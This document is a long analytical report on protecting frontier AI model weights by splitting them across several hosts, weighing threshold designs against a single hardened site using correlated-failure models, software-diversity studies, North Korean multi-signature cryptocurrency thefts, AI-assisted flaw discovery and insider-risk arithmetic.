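The binomial failure rate model, another of these models, divides shared causes of failure into "lethal shocks", which disable every component, and lesser shocks, after which each component has the same chance of failing. Its designers at first included only lesser shocks and found that the model underestimated how often many components fail at once. Attackers could deliver a lethal shock by using a flaw that opens every host, or a lesser one by using a new hacking tool that works on most hosts. The arrival of a better attacker is also a lesser shock.

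### The attacker's strength as a common cause

Hosts can fall together even if they have no software, suppliers or staff in common, because they all face the same attacker.

Suppose that there is a 20 per cent chance that the attacker is strong and an 80 per cent chance that it is weak. A strong attacker breaches each host with probability 0.9, and a weak one with probability 0.025. Once we know which kind of attacker it is, breaches of different hosts are independent. Each host's overall risk is still

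0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.20.

But the chance that all three fall is

0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.025³ = 0.146.

This is 18 times the 0.8 per cent that independence predicts. If a strong attacker breaches the hardened site with probability 0.48 and a weak one with probability 0.005, the site's overall risk is still 0.2 × 0.48 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.10. The single site is now safer than the 3-of-3 design, though neither *p* nor *q* has changed. Splitting the weights stops weak attackers almost completely, but most of the risk comes from strong ones.

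Extra hosts reduce the risk from a strong attacker, since each still has a one-in-ten chance of stopping it, but they don't reduce the risk from a flaw that opens everything. The improvement is slow, and the developer would need seven hosts, with a threshold of seven, to bring the chance of theft below the hardened site's 10 per cent.

The result is sensitive to the strong attacker's chance of success at a single host. If that chance were 0.75 instead of 0.9, with the weak attacker's raised to 0.0625 to keep *q* at 0.20, all three hosts would fall 8.5 per cent of the time and the split design would again be more secure. Against the strong attacker alone, the break-even chance is about 0.78, the cube root of 0.48.

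That comparison is also the relevant one for a developer worried about states. An average over all attackers would be misleading if most of them are criminals whom either design would stop. Against an OC5 operation, the figures in this example are 48 per cent for the site and 73 per cent for the three hosts. Some of the variation remains even then, because OC5 operations also differ, for example in whether their existing tools work on the hosts' equipment.

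### Why joint breaches are likelier than independence predicts

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained this effect in general terms. NASA wanted to know whether aircraft could run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and take a majority vote of their outputs. Many engineers hoped that independently written versions would fail independently.

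Their model starts from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of all the programs that people might write for the task that would fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs the system might meet gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E means the average and Var the variance, which measures how widely θ is spread around its average. The first term on the right is the probability of joint failure under independence, and the second is the amount that uneven difficulty adds to it. Because a variance is never negative, joint failure is at least as likely as it would be under independence, and equally likely only if every input is equally hard.

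Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins. Both come up tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another, and the conditions are equally likely. Each coin shows tails half the time overall, so assuming independence would give two tails 25 per cent of the time. The true figure is the average of 16 and 36 per cent, which is 26 per cent. Neither coin affects the other, but seeing one tail makes the second condition more likely, which makes another tail more likely.

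For a split design, *x* is a whole attack, including the attacker's tools, people and timing, and θ(*x*) is the probability that the attack compromises a given host. In the example with strong and weak attackers, θ has a mean of 0.20 and a variance of 0.1225. If hosts were compromised independently, the probability of losing two given hosts would be 0.20² = 0.04. Correlation adds the variance to this, which makes the probability 0.04 + 0.1225 = 0.1625. The added amount is about three times the probability under independence.

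The penalty can be far bigger when most attacks fail against every host. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which every program handles the same 99 per cent of inputs correctly, and the rest are hard to varying degrees. A typical program fails 0.58 per cent of the time. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail about 0.003 per cent of the time, but in the example they both fail 0.37 per cent of the time, around 110 times as often. Adding the second program therefore removes only about a third of the risk. Security could easily follow the same pattern, with every host stopping every attack for years until one comes that most of them can't stop.

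So separate management doesn't guarantee independent breaches. Three organisations may never speak to each other and still find the same things difficult to defend.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated the effect of adding versions. They assumed a population of programs that fail on average on two in 10,000 inputs, with no input causing more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but in their model it takes 17.

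Their majority vote corresponds to a split design whose threshold is just over half the hosts, such as 2-of-3 or 3-of-5. They found that extra versions reduce failures only on inputs that fewer than half the programs get wrong, and make a wrong majority more likely on harder inputs. The strong attacker, with its 90 per cent chance at each host, corresponds to a hard input. Averaged over both kinds of attacker, a 2-of-3 design loses the weights 19.6 per cent of the time and a 3-of-5 design 19.8 per cent, so the two extra hosts slightly raise the risk. Adding hosts lowers the risk if the thief must breach all of them, from 14.6 per cent for 3-of-3 to 11.8 per cent for 5-of-5.

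### What deliberate diversity can change

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws all the programs from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that have to use different methods, so that what one finds hard another may find easy. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

P(A and B both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

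The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to defeat both methods and negative if inputs that defeat one tend not to defeat the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two methods can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that half of all attacks exploit software flaws and half rely on recruiting staff. Host A is breached by 35 per cent of the software attacks and 5 per cent of the recruitment attempts, and the reverse is true of host B, so each has an overall risk of 20 per cent. An attack of either kind breaches both hosts with probability 0.35 × 0.05, or 1.75 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if the breaches were independent. Two hosts that both resembled A would both be breached 6.25 per cent of the time.

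The formula assumes that both hosts face the same attack, but an attacker can choose a different method for each. A state with enough money could use a software flaw against A and recruit someone at B. It would then have a 35 per cent chance of success at each host and, if the two efforts were independent, about a 12 per cent chance at both. Against such an attacker, the diverse pair does much worse than predicted under independence.

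Diversity would still have forced the state to succeed at two different things. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with a group of servers. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server faces more work as servers are added, but one who finds a back door in software they all run can get into the rest with almost no extra effort. However, the more a state can spend on parallel efforts, the less a defender should count on a negative covariance, and a reasonable aim is to get it close to zero.

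Another limit of diversity is that a host chosen for being different may be less secure. Suppose that two similar, well-run hosts each have a 10 per cent risk of being breached, with a covariance of 0.03, so an attacker breaches both 4 per cent of the time. Replacing one with an unrelated host that the attacker breaches half the time reduces the covariance to zero but raises the joint risk to 5 per cent. Littlewood and colleagues warn of this trade-off.

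They also report that diversity can backfire when a system needs a majority of its parts to work, but not when one working part is enough. A 3-of-3 split avoids this risk because one unbreached host is enough to protect the weights, but a 2-of-3 split doesn't, because two hosts must stay unbreached.

Suppose three suppliers each serve a different pair of the three hosts, and the attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of compromising each supplier. A compromised supplier gives the attacker access to both of its customers. Each host has two suppliers, so its risk is 19 per cent. In a 2-of-3 design, the attacker can steal the weights by compromising any one supplier, which has a 27 per cent chance of happening. If all three hosts instead depended on a single supplier with a 19 per cent risk, the chance of theft would be 19 per cent. In a 3-of-3 design, the attacker must compromise two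 of the three suppliers, so the chance of theft is only 2.8 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the single supplier.

If a developer has more hosts than kinds of equipment, Littlewood and Miller's results favour spreading the kinds evenly. Suppose there are five hosts, all five shares are needed to reconstruct the weights, and three makes of processor are equally good. Two hosts should then use the first make, two the second and one the third, rather than three hosts using the same make.

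A developer cannot work out the covariance from any of this. Experiments on software have repeatedly found it to be positive. In one, reported in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 48 programs written by AI agents failed together 3.7 times as often as would be expected if their failures were independent.

### One breach after another

All these models can be written in the same form, which follows the order in which an attacker might work:

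P(all three) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two).

If, for illustration, an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of breaching the first host, a 60 per cent chance at the second once it has breached the first, and an 80 per cent chance at the third once it has breached both, it gets all three shares with probability 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.096. The 3-of-3 design's risk is then slightly lower than the hardened site's 10 per cent. The table compares this with the earlier examples, all with *q* = 0.20.

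| Assumption | First host | Second, given the first | Third, given both | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent breaches | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| Common cause, *c* = 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.054 |
| Step-by-step example | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.096 |
| Common cause, *c* = 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.101 |
| Strong or weak attacker | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.146 |

The 3-of-3 design resists theft better when the product of the two middle columns is below *p*/*q*, which is 0.5 here. The beta-factor rule has the same limit, but here we don't need to know why the hosts are compromised together. A shared flaw, a skilled attacker, and passwords found at the first host that also work at the second all raise the product.

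A 2-of-3 design tolerates less correlation. With the step-by-step figures, a given pair of hosts falls with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Adding the three pairs triple-counts the case where all three hosts fall, which has probability 0.096, so the chance of theft is 3 × 0.12 − 2 × 0.096 = 0.168. If hosts are twice as easy to breach as the site and correlated to this degree, a 2-of-3 design is clearly worse than the single site.

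Later breaches can also become harder if somebody notices the earlier ones. Suppose that after each of the first two breaches, the hosts have a 30 per cent chance of discovering the theft and refreshing their shares before the attacker reaches the next host. If a refresh ends the operation, the attacker's chance of success falls from 9.6 per cent to 0.096 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 4.7 per cent. Detection helps only if the breaches are far enough apart in time for the hosts to react.

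Statistics on how often organisations are breached can at best supply the first number in the chain. To choose between the designs, a developer needs to know how often an attacker who has breached one well-defended organisation also breaches a second, of the kind that might hold another share, before the next refresh.

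## Evidence on whether separate hosts fall together

No one has published a figure for how often separate hosts are compromised together at organisations that guard secrets as valuable as a frontier model. The closest evidence comes from experiments on separately written software, counts of the flaws that different products share, and North Korean thefts from cryptocurrency systems that were supposed to need several keys.

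### Programs written separately

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson ran the best-known experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine write the same program from one specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and the researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests.

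Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million more random cases and compared the answers with those of a trusted version. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. Three or more failed together in 704 cases, when less than one would be expected.

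We can use their tables to work out the same chain of probabilities as in the last section. A program picked at random failed in 0.07 per cent of cases. When it did, a second program also failed 1.8 per cent of the time, and when both failed, a third failed 8.5 per cent of the time. The failures were therefore strongly correlated, but a second program still gave the right answer in about 98 per cent of the cases where the first failed.

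Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than others. One Virginia program failed in 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed in all of the same cases. Another pair, also from different universities, failed together 15 times, close to the 11 expected if their failures were independent. Students on opposite sides of the country made the same mistakes. Several forgot, for example, that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved more than one program, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody.

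These figures describe random inputs, whereas an attacker searches for an input that works and needs only one, however rare. Pairing each Virginia program with each Irvine program gives 162 pairs. In 36 of them, at least one of the million cases made both programs fail, so a single attack would have been enough. In another 54, both programs failed but never on the same case, so an attacker would have needed two attacks. In the remaining 72, at least one program never failed, and that program would have been as safe alone as in the pair.

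Diversity therefore made the attacker do more work in 54 of the 90 pairs it could have beaten. How much that helps a split design depends on how hard it is for a state to find a second flaw.

The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little work experience. Knight and Leveson said they didn't know whether the result would extend to other programs. Some supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it.

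A developer can't settle by its own tests whether separate hosts would fall together. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. The same problem applies to hosts, because a few failed test attacks are weak evidence of whether a state could breach all three.

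### Flaws that operating systems share

Most hosts buy their software instead of writing it. In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) therefore studied 11 operating systems that a host could have installed. They took reports dated 1994 to 2011 from the US government's public database of security flaws, removed invalid entries, and counted how many of the remaining 2,270 flaws affected both systems in each of the 55 possible pairs.

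The table gives some of their results for a locked-down server with no extra applications and no remote logins, kept in a physically protected room. A machine that only holds a share would be much like this server. The table counts only flaws that an attacker could use over a network.

| Pair of systems | Flaws in each | Shared flaws | Shared, as a proportion of the smaller total |
|---|---|---|---|
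| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 138 and 56 | 40 | 71% |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 62 and 90 | 33 | 53% |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 28 and 69 | 13 | 46% |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 108 and 69 | 6 | 9% |
| Debian and Windows 2003 | 28 and 138 | 1 | 4% |
| OpenBSD and Windows 2003 | 62 and 138 | 2 | 3% |
| Red Hat and Windows 2008 | 69 and 56 | 0 | 0% |

In the paper's full table, 18 of the 55 pairs of operating systems share no flaws (21 according to its text). Only seven flaws affected four or more systems. Three of those let an attacker take control of the machine, and most of the others could only disrupt service. Hosts that run operating systems from unrelated families can therefore avoid most shared flaws of this kind, but hosts that run different releases from the same vendor cannot.

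This is the most encouraging evidence for a split design, but the database lists only reported flaws, and a state-level attacker relies on unreported ones. Every system in the table also had dozens of flaws of its own. An attacker that already knows one unreported flaw in Debian and another in Windows doesn't need a flaw that affects both.

Garcia and colleagues answer that separate flaws take time to find, and a vendor may fix the first while the attacker is still looking for the last. This argument is good for an attacker who starts from nothing, but weaker for an OC5 operation, which starts with tools left over from earlier work. However, their count probably overstates the danger from shared flaws, because they assumed that one attack program would work on every system with the flaw, when an attacker may have to write a new version for each.

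The study is also limited to operating systems. A flaw found in 2008 affected five of the eleven systems because they used the same popular program for looking up internet addresses. Garcia and colleagues concluded that it is unwise to run the same server software everywhere. In a split design, every host would normally run the same program for storing and refreshing shares, because the developer would write it once and give each host a copy. Using different operating systems also doesn't help if the flaw is in the hardware, as with the physical attacks on Intel and AMD processors described earlier.

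### State thefts from systems that needed several keys

A real operation can also target people and suppliers, which the software studies don't cover. The best record of a state attacking threshold systems comes from cryptocurrency. Many projects keep money in multi-signature wallets, which pay out only when *k* of *n* key-holders sign. Each holder has their own complete key instead of a share of one secret, but the threshold works the same way.

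North Korean hackers have stolen about $12.8 billion in 100 incidents since 2017, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026). Five of those incidents account for $9.1 billion. The table covers five thefts from systems with a known threshold, and not all of them are among the largest.

| Theft | Signatures needed | What the attackers had to compromise | What the signers had in common |
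|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022, about $620 million | 5 of 9 | One company | A permission to sign for someone else that nobody had withdrawn |
| Harmony, June 2022, about $100 million | 2 of 5 | Two keys | Not publicly established |
| Radiant Capital, October 2024, about $50 million | 3 of 11 | Three developers' computers | One infected file |
| Bybit, February 2025, about $1.5 billion | 3 | One software supplier | The web page on which they approved payments |
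| Drift, April 2026, about $285 million | 2 of 5 | Two signers' approvals | A procedure that hid what they were signing |

The game company Sky Mavis mainly ran the Ronin network and held four of its nine keys. A fifth belonged to a separate body, the Axie DAO, which had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf during a busy period in late 2021. The arrangement ended that December, but nobody removed the permission. An attacker who broke into Sky Mavis therefore got all five signatures. The company noticed six days after the theft, when a customer could not withdraw money. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking unit.

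The FBI also attributed the Harmony theft to Lazarus. Harmony said the attackers obtained and decrypted keys that it had stored encrypted, but its public account doesn't establish whether they got the second key in the same intrusion as the first or in a separate one. The attackers needed two keys, so without that detail the theft is weak evidence either way on whether separate hosts fall together.

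Radiant's signers worked in different places and kept their keys on separate hardware devices. In September 2024 someone posing as a former contractor sent a file to a developer, who passed it on to colleagues for comment. The file infected at least three computers with malware that displayed ordinary transactions on screen while the signers' devices approved the thieves' transactions. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, blamed a group linked to North Korea.

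At Bybit, the attackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company that supplied the wallet's web interface, and altered the interface so that the signers thought they were approving a routine transfer. They didn't need to infect any signer's computer, and they "never broke the smart contract", according to *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*. A threshold of 30 would have given no more protection than a threshold of three if all 30 signers had used the same page. The FBI attributed this theft to North Korea as well.

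Shortly before the theft, the trading platform Drift replaced four of its five signers and lowered the number of signatures required from three to two, according to Rekt's *Drift Protocol*. These changes made the attackers' job easier. The attackers tricked signers into approving transactions whose real effect was hidden, using a feature of the Solana blockchain that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely. An analysis quoted by SecurityWeek found that the second signature on the decisive change came within one second of the first. The change took effect immediately because Drift had set no waiting period. The Hacker News (2026) reports that TRM Labs found the critical weakness was this deception and the missing delay, not a software bug.

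Replacing the signers partly resembled refreshing shares, because a departed signer's approval no longer counts. Yet Rekt reports that within days the attackers had obtained a fresh approval under the new arrangement. The evidence that North Korea was responsible is also less settled in this case. DL News reports that the analysis firm Elliptic linked the theft to North Korea, while index.vn reports that Drift said Mandiant had not yet confirmed who did it.

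In the largest theft of 2026, attackers bypassed the keys and took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October. The FBI blamed North Korea (Radcliffe, 2026, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The attackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the company's internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, explains that exchanges keep some wallets that pay customers automatically, with no person checking. He writes that Binance's own systems signed whatever the attackers wrote, without anyone stealing its keys, and that Bitget, another exchange, had lost $387 million in the same way a month earlier.

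The Binance case shows the danger of letting key-holders answer requests automatically, as the holders of a split model key would probably have to do for a large public service. It isn't evidence of how well a threshold works, because the number of keys those systems applied would not have mattered.

One intrusion was enough to reach the signing threshold at Ronin and Bybit, and one file was enough at Radiant. Once the attackers could get the first signature, their chance of getting the second was close to 1. Michael Pearl of the security firm Cyvers drew a similar lesson from Bybit and Drift, telling reporters that the number of signers was not the core issue.

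### How far the thefts carry over to weights

These cases can't give us a value for *c* or β because attacks that fall short of the threshold, such as those where the attacker gets one key and gives up, rarely make the news. We would need to know how many threshold systems North Korea attacked without success, which only North Korea knows.

The thefts are also a closer analogy for some split designs than for others. In most of them, the attackers got the legitimate key holders to approve something instead of taking their keys. A host that only stores a share has nothing to approve, so a thief has to copy whole shares, each as large as the model. In the Binance theft, most of the money left in about 20 minutes, whereas copying a single share can take hours, or months to years if the host has an output cap.

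The holders of a split key are much more exposed. They routinely approve requests, the key is tiny, and one successful deception gives the attacker the key permanently. If all three holders check requests on software from one supplier, they are in the same position as Bybit's signers. Secret-shared weights face the same risk whenever the hosts return their shares to restore a backup, although a thief making a false request would still have to get the hosts to send terabytes to the wrong place.

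The need for secrecy, however, makes shares harder to steal than cryptocurrency. A cryptocurrency thief doesn't mind being discovered once the money has moved, but someone collecting shares has to stay unnoticed until they have enough, because hosts that detect the theft can refresh the shares. Hosts may not notice in time, though. Drift said the operation against it had lasted six months, and Sky Mavis took six days to notice that $620 million was gone.

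A developer could choose hosts that are more independent of each other than the keyholders in these projects were. People who worked together held most of the keys at Ronin and Radiant, so an infected file could spread from one signer to the next. Three unrelated companies wouldn't normally share files that way. But they might still buy the same software, and Ronin's fifth key belonged to a nominally separate organisation.

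The developer should therefore work out the smallest number of separate intrusions that would reach *k* hosts, which can be fewer than *k*. This count should consider suppliers, old permissions and administrators with access to several hosts. At Ronin, the threshold was five, but one intrusion was enough to reach it. This analysis can only find links that somebody thinks to look for, but the links at Ronin and Bybit could have been found before the thefts.

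### What AI does to correlation

Most of this evidence dates from when skilled people needed weeks or months to find a new flaw. That is changing, and it could affect a split design more than a single site, because a split design relies on the second and third breaches being hard.

US senator Mark Warner told a Senate committee on 11 June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and he attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) gives a more cautious account from an anonymous official, who confirmed that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model on highly secure government systems. The official said the model identified certain flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it could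 exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

If Warner's account is accurate, one tool got into many systems that were each supposed to be secure. Anyone with such a tool would be the strong attacker of the last section, who gets into most hosts whether or not they share software. If the official's account is accurate instead, we know only that the systems had flaws, as nearly all systems do. The official presumably knows more about the tests than a senator repeating a briefing, so the official's weaker version seems safer to rely on.

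However, neither version favours a hardened site. Classified networks are about the closest thing the US government has to one, so the tests are as much a reason to worry about *p* as about *q*.

Other attackers are unlikely to be far behind. More than 100 security experts wrote to the US government that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, according to a longer version of the story from the Associated Press (2026). CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* notes that freely available models have run about six to eight months behind the leading companies' models. A state-level attacker that has built or stolen a model would not need to wait that long.

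One way AI can make joint breaches more likely is by finding a flaw in something all the hosts use, which raises *c*. Curry (2026), in *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, reports that the NSA was testing Mythos on Microsoft's software in the spring of 2026, and nearly all organisations use some Microsoft products.

AI can also make separate flaws easier to find. Suppose three hosts run unrelated software and the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding a usable flaw in each before the next refresh. The chance of finding all three is then 0.1 per cent. If AI raises the chance for each host to 80 per cent, the chance of finding all three rises to 51 per cent. Most of the protection is lost, even though the hosts share no flaw and the searches are still independent. Garcia and colleagues' argument that separate flaws delay the attacker depends on the search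 being slow.

AI helps attackers less with bribing an employee, planting a device or getting into a building, so it makes the most difference against hosts they can reach over a network. Hosts in a split design must be reachable this way if they refresh their shares or compute together online.

### Faster patching and cheaper diversity

Defenders can use the same tools. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) of 22 June, the heads of the US, UK, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies wrote that AI could help organisations find flaws earlier and respond faster. But they warned that it was shortening the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is used in an attack, and they expected a fundamental change within months. They urged organisations to install security updates sooner. CyberScoop points out that the statement cites no specific secret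 sources and that its advice is much the same as it has been for decades. In August, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other organisations wrote of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats* (2026).

These predictions come from people well placed to see the problem, but some of the companies sell both the models and the defences. Nobody has yet measured whether joint breaches have become more common. We can still work out how a shorter window would affect each design.

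Suppose a flaw becomes known in software that every facility runs, and each facility decides independently when to install the update. The table gives the chance, based on illustrative inputs, that the attacker can still use the flaw to steal the weights.

| Chance that a facility has updated before the attack | One site | 2 of 3 hosts | 3 of 3 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
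| 30% | 70% | 78.4% | 34.3% |

With slow attackers, the 3-of-3 design is 11 times safer than the single site, because one prompt host is enough to protect the weights. With fast attackers it is only twice as safe, and the 2-of-3 design has become worse than the site. (A real hardened site would do better than the table suggests, because it runs less software and the attacker would have further layers to get through.)

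Installing every update immediately is also risky, because an attacker may have tampered with one, as the Bybit thieves tampered with Safe's web page, and all the hosts that install it would fall together. Unlike a single site, a 3-of-3 design can avoid this by having one host update immediately while another waits a few weeks to see whether anything goes wrong. The attacker then needs both a tampered update to open the first host and a known flaw that the second hasn't yet patched. In a 2-of-3 design, the third host has to follow one of these two policies, so a single tampered update or known flaw can open two hosts.

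AI has also made it cheaper to give hosts different software. Writing a program three times used to cost about three times as much as writing it once. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have cut this cost significantly and that people have begun to experiment with many versions of the same program. A developer could use language models to write several versions of the program that stores and refreshes the shares, which would otherwise be identical at every host. The developer should probably not have one model write all the versions. The AI-written programs in the experiment mentioned earlier still failed together more often than chance would explain, and a model that overlooks a mistake while writing may overlook it again while checking.

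The hosts can now diversify their software quite cheaply, but they will find it much harder to stop depending on the same few hardware suppliers. A model can't produce a new make of processor as it can a new program, and only a few companies sell chips that can run a frontier model.

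## More staff, more targets and a divided budget

Each host in a split design brings its own administrators, guards, suppliers and owners. With three hosts, a state that wants the weights has three groups of people to bribe and three buildings to enter, and a developer with a fixed budget has less to spend on securing each. Extra hosts could therefore add more exposure than protection. Whether they do depends mostly on how many people can reach more than one share and on the minimum cost of securing a facility.

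### Counting disloyal employees

Suppose each person with access has a 0.001 chance of being disloyal, independently of everyone else. If *m* people have access, the chance that at least one is disloyal is 1 − 0.999ᵐ.

For a hardened site with 50 such people, this comes to 4.9 per cent. Outside hosts may well be laxer about access, so suppose that 200 people at each of the three can reach its share. The chance that a given host has a disloyal person is then 18 per cent, but a thief who needs all three shares needs a disloyal person at every host, and the chance of that is 0.181³, or 0.6 per cent. The split design therefore has about an eighth of the risk, even though twelve times as many people have access.

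| Arrangement | People with access | Chance of enough disloyal people |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 50 | 4.9% |
| 3 of 3 hosts | 600 | 0.6% |
| 3 of 3 hosts, plus 20 people with access to all | 620 | 2.6% |
| 2 of 3 hosts | 600 | 8.7% |
| 2 of 3 hosts, plus 20 people with access to all | 620 | 10.5% |

The 20 people in the third row might be the developer's engineers, who maintain the share software everywhere, or a contractor's staff who look after the machines at all three hosts. They make up 3 per cent of the people with access but account for about three-quarters of the risk, because one disloyal person among them is enough to steal the weights. With 44 such people, the 3-of-3 design would be no safer than the single hardened site. Total headcount therefore matters much less than who can reach several hosts.

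With a threshold of two, the critic is right even if the hosts share no staff. To match the site, the three hosts could have only about 145 people each, rather than 200.

### When a state does the recruiting

This arithmetic is based on disloyalty occurring at random. In one respect that overstates the split design's risk, since three disloyal employees at three different companies would still have to find each other. But a state chooses whom to approach, targets every host at once and coordinates the people it recruits. Larger staffs also give it more vacancies in which to place its own candidates.

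Suppose a recruiter approaches employees one at a time, and each has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing, a 20 per cent chance of reporting the approach, and a 70 per cent chance of refusing and keeping quiet. The recruiter carries on until somebody agrees or reports. The chance that an agreement comes first is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or one in three. The number of employees doesn't affect this result as long as there are enough of them to approach, so a staff of 50 is hardly safer against this recruiter than a staff of 200.

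The threshold still helps. If a report at any host ends the operation for good, the recruiter has a 33 per cent chance of success at a single site and a 3.7 per cent chance at all three hosts. Suppose a more ruthless service threatens employees' relatives, so that 40 per cent agree and only 10 per cent report. Its chance is 80 per cent at each host and 51 per cent at all three. If the developer thinks the two kinds of recruiter are equally likely, the overall chance of losing all three shares is 27 per cent, whereas multiplying the average risk at each host would give 18 per cent. The risks are not independent because the same money, threats and skilled recruiters work at every host, as was the case with strong and weak attackers.

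Reporting matters a great deal in this example. RAND cites a US Defense Department study which found that colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data. In a split design, a host that learns somebody has approached its staff also has to tell the other hosts, so they can look for recruits among their own staff and refresh the shares. A company may hesitate to admit to outsiders that somebody has tried to bribe its employees.

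### Limits on access and two-person approval

A single site's first defence against insiders is to have fewer of them. For level 3, RAND suggests three limits, which depend on what people can do:

| Type of access | Limit | Chance that at least one is disloyal, at 0.001 each |
|---|---|---|
| Running their own code on the weights, with capped output | 100 people | 9.5% |
| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 people | 4.9% |
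| Making copies of the weights | 20 people | 2.0% |

The largest group, approved researchers, is the least dangerous. RAND suggests that each researcher might get an output allowance of one gigabyte a month. At that rate, a disloyal researcher would need 83 years to take a 1-terabyte model, or about six years with the 14-fold compression described earlier. A disloyal person with permission to copy the weights could take them in a day, unless someone else had to approve the copying.

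RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that nobody can secure the weights without cutting that number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND addresses the dispute with the narrow functions described earlier, which reduce the number of researchers who need direct access.

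Hosts that only store shares can settle the matter more easily, because nobody does research on a share. They need administrators and guards, and 200 people is far more than the job requires. With 20 people at each of three hosts, the chance of a disloyal person at every one is below one in 100,000, and almost all the remaining risk comes from people with access to several hosts. (RAND's level 3 also bars outside services from the weights altogether. An outside host breaks the wording of that rule if a share counts as weights, but arguably not its purpose, since a share alone reveals nothing about them.)

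Multi-person approval is the single site's main defence against one disloyal employee. If every action that could release the weights needs two people, the thief needs two disloyal people among the 50. The chance of that is 0.12 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for three hosts without such a rule. If the hosts adopt the rule too, their risk falls to about 0.03 per cent, even though 20 people can reach all of them. A well-run single site can therefore get most of the protection that splitting offers against a lone traitor, with some inconvenience.

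Such a rule works only if nobody can get round it. RAND warns about features that let an engineer force a change through and direct access to the files underneath the approval system. At level 4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before any change to the code that handles the weights. The delay gives several people time to see the change and stops an intruder who controls a few employees' computers from proposing and approving something overnight. Guards must also prevent even a pair of employees from reaching the protected machines without further approval.

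Two-person approval also sets a threshold, but software and managers enforce it, so an administrator who can alter the approval software can act alone. Under secret sharing, an administrator at one host has only one of the three shares needed and cannot derive the others from it.

### Sagan's warning about extra guards

The best-known argument that more protection can reduce security comes from the nuclear industry. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire.

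He gave three reasons. Each additional guard might be an insider working for the attackers, and one insider can defeat the precautions that all the others rely on. Guards may also shirk, because each assumes a colleague will deal with any trouble. Finally, an organisation that feels safer may take risks that offset the extra protection.

The evidence for the first reason is strong. Insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, according to CISAC's *Insider threats biggest challenge to nuclear security*, an account of Sagan's work. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which Sagan wrote with Matthew Bunn of Harvard, cites a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. It also describes the assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira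 Gandhi in October 1984 by two of her Sikh bodyguards, whom she had kept on after ordering a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists that year.

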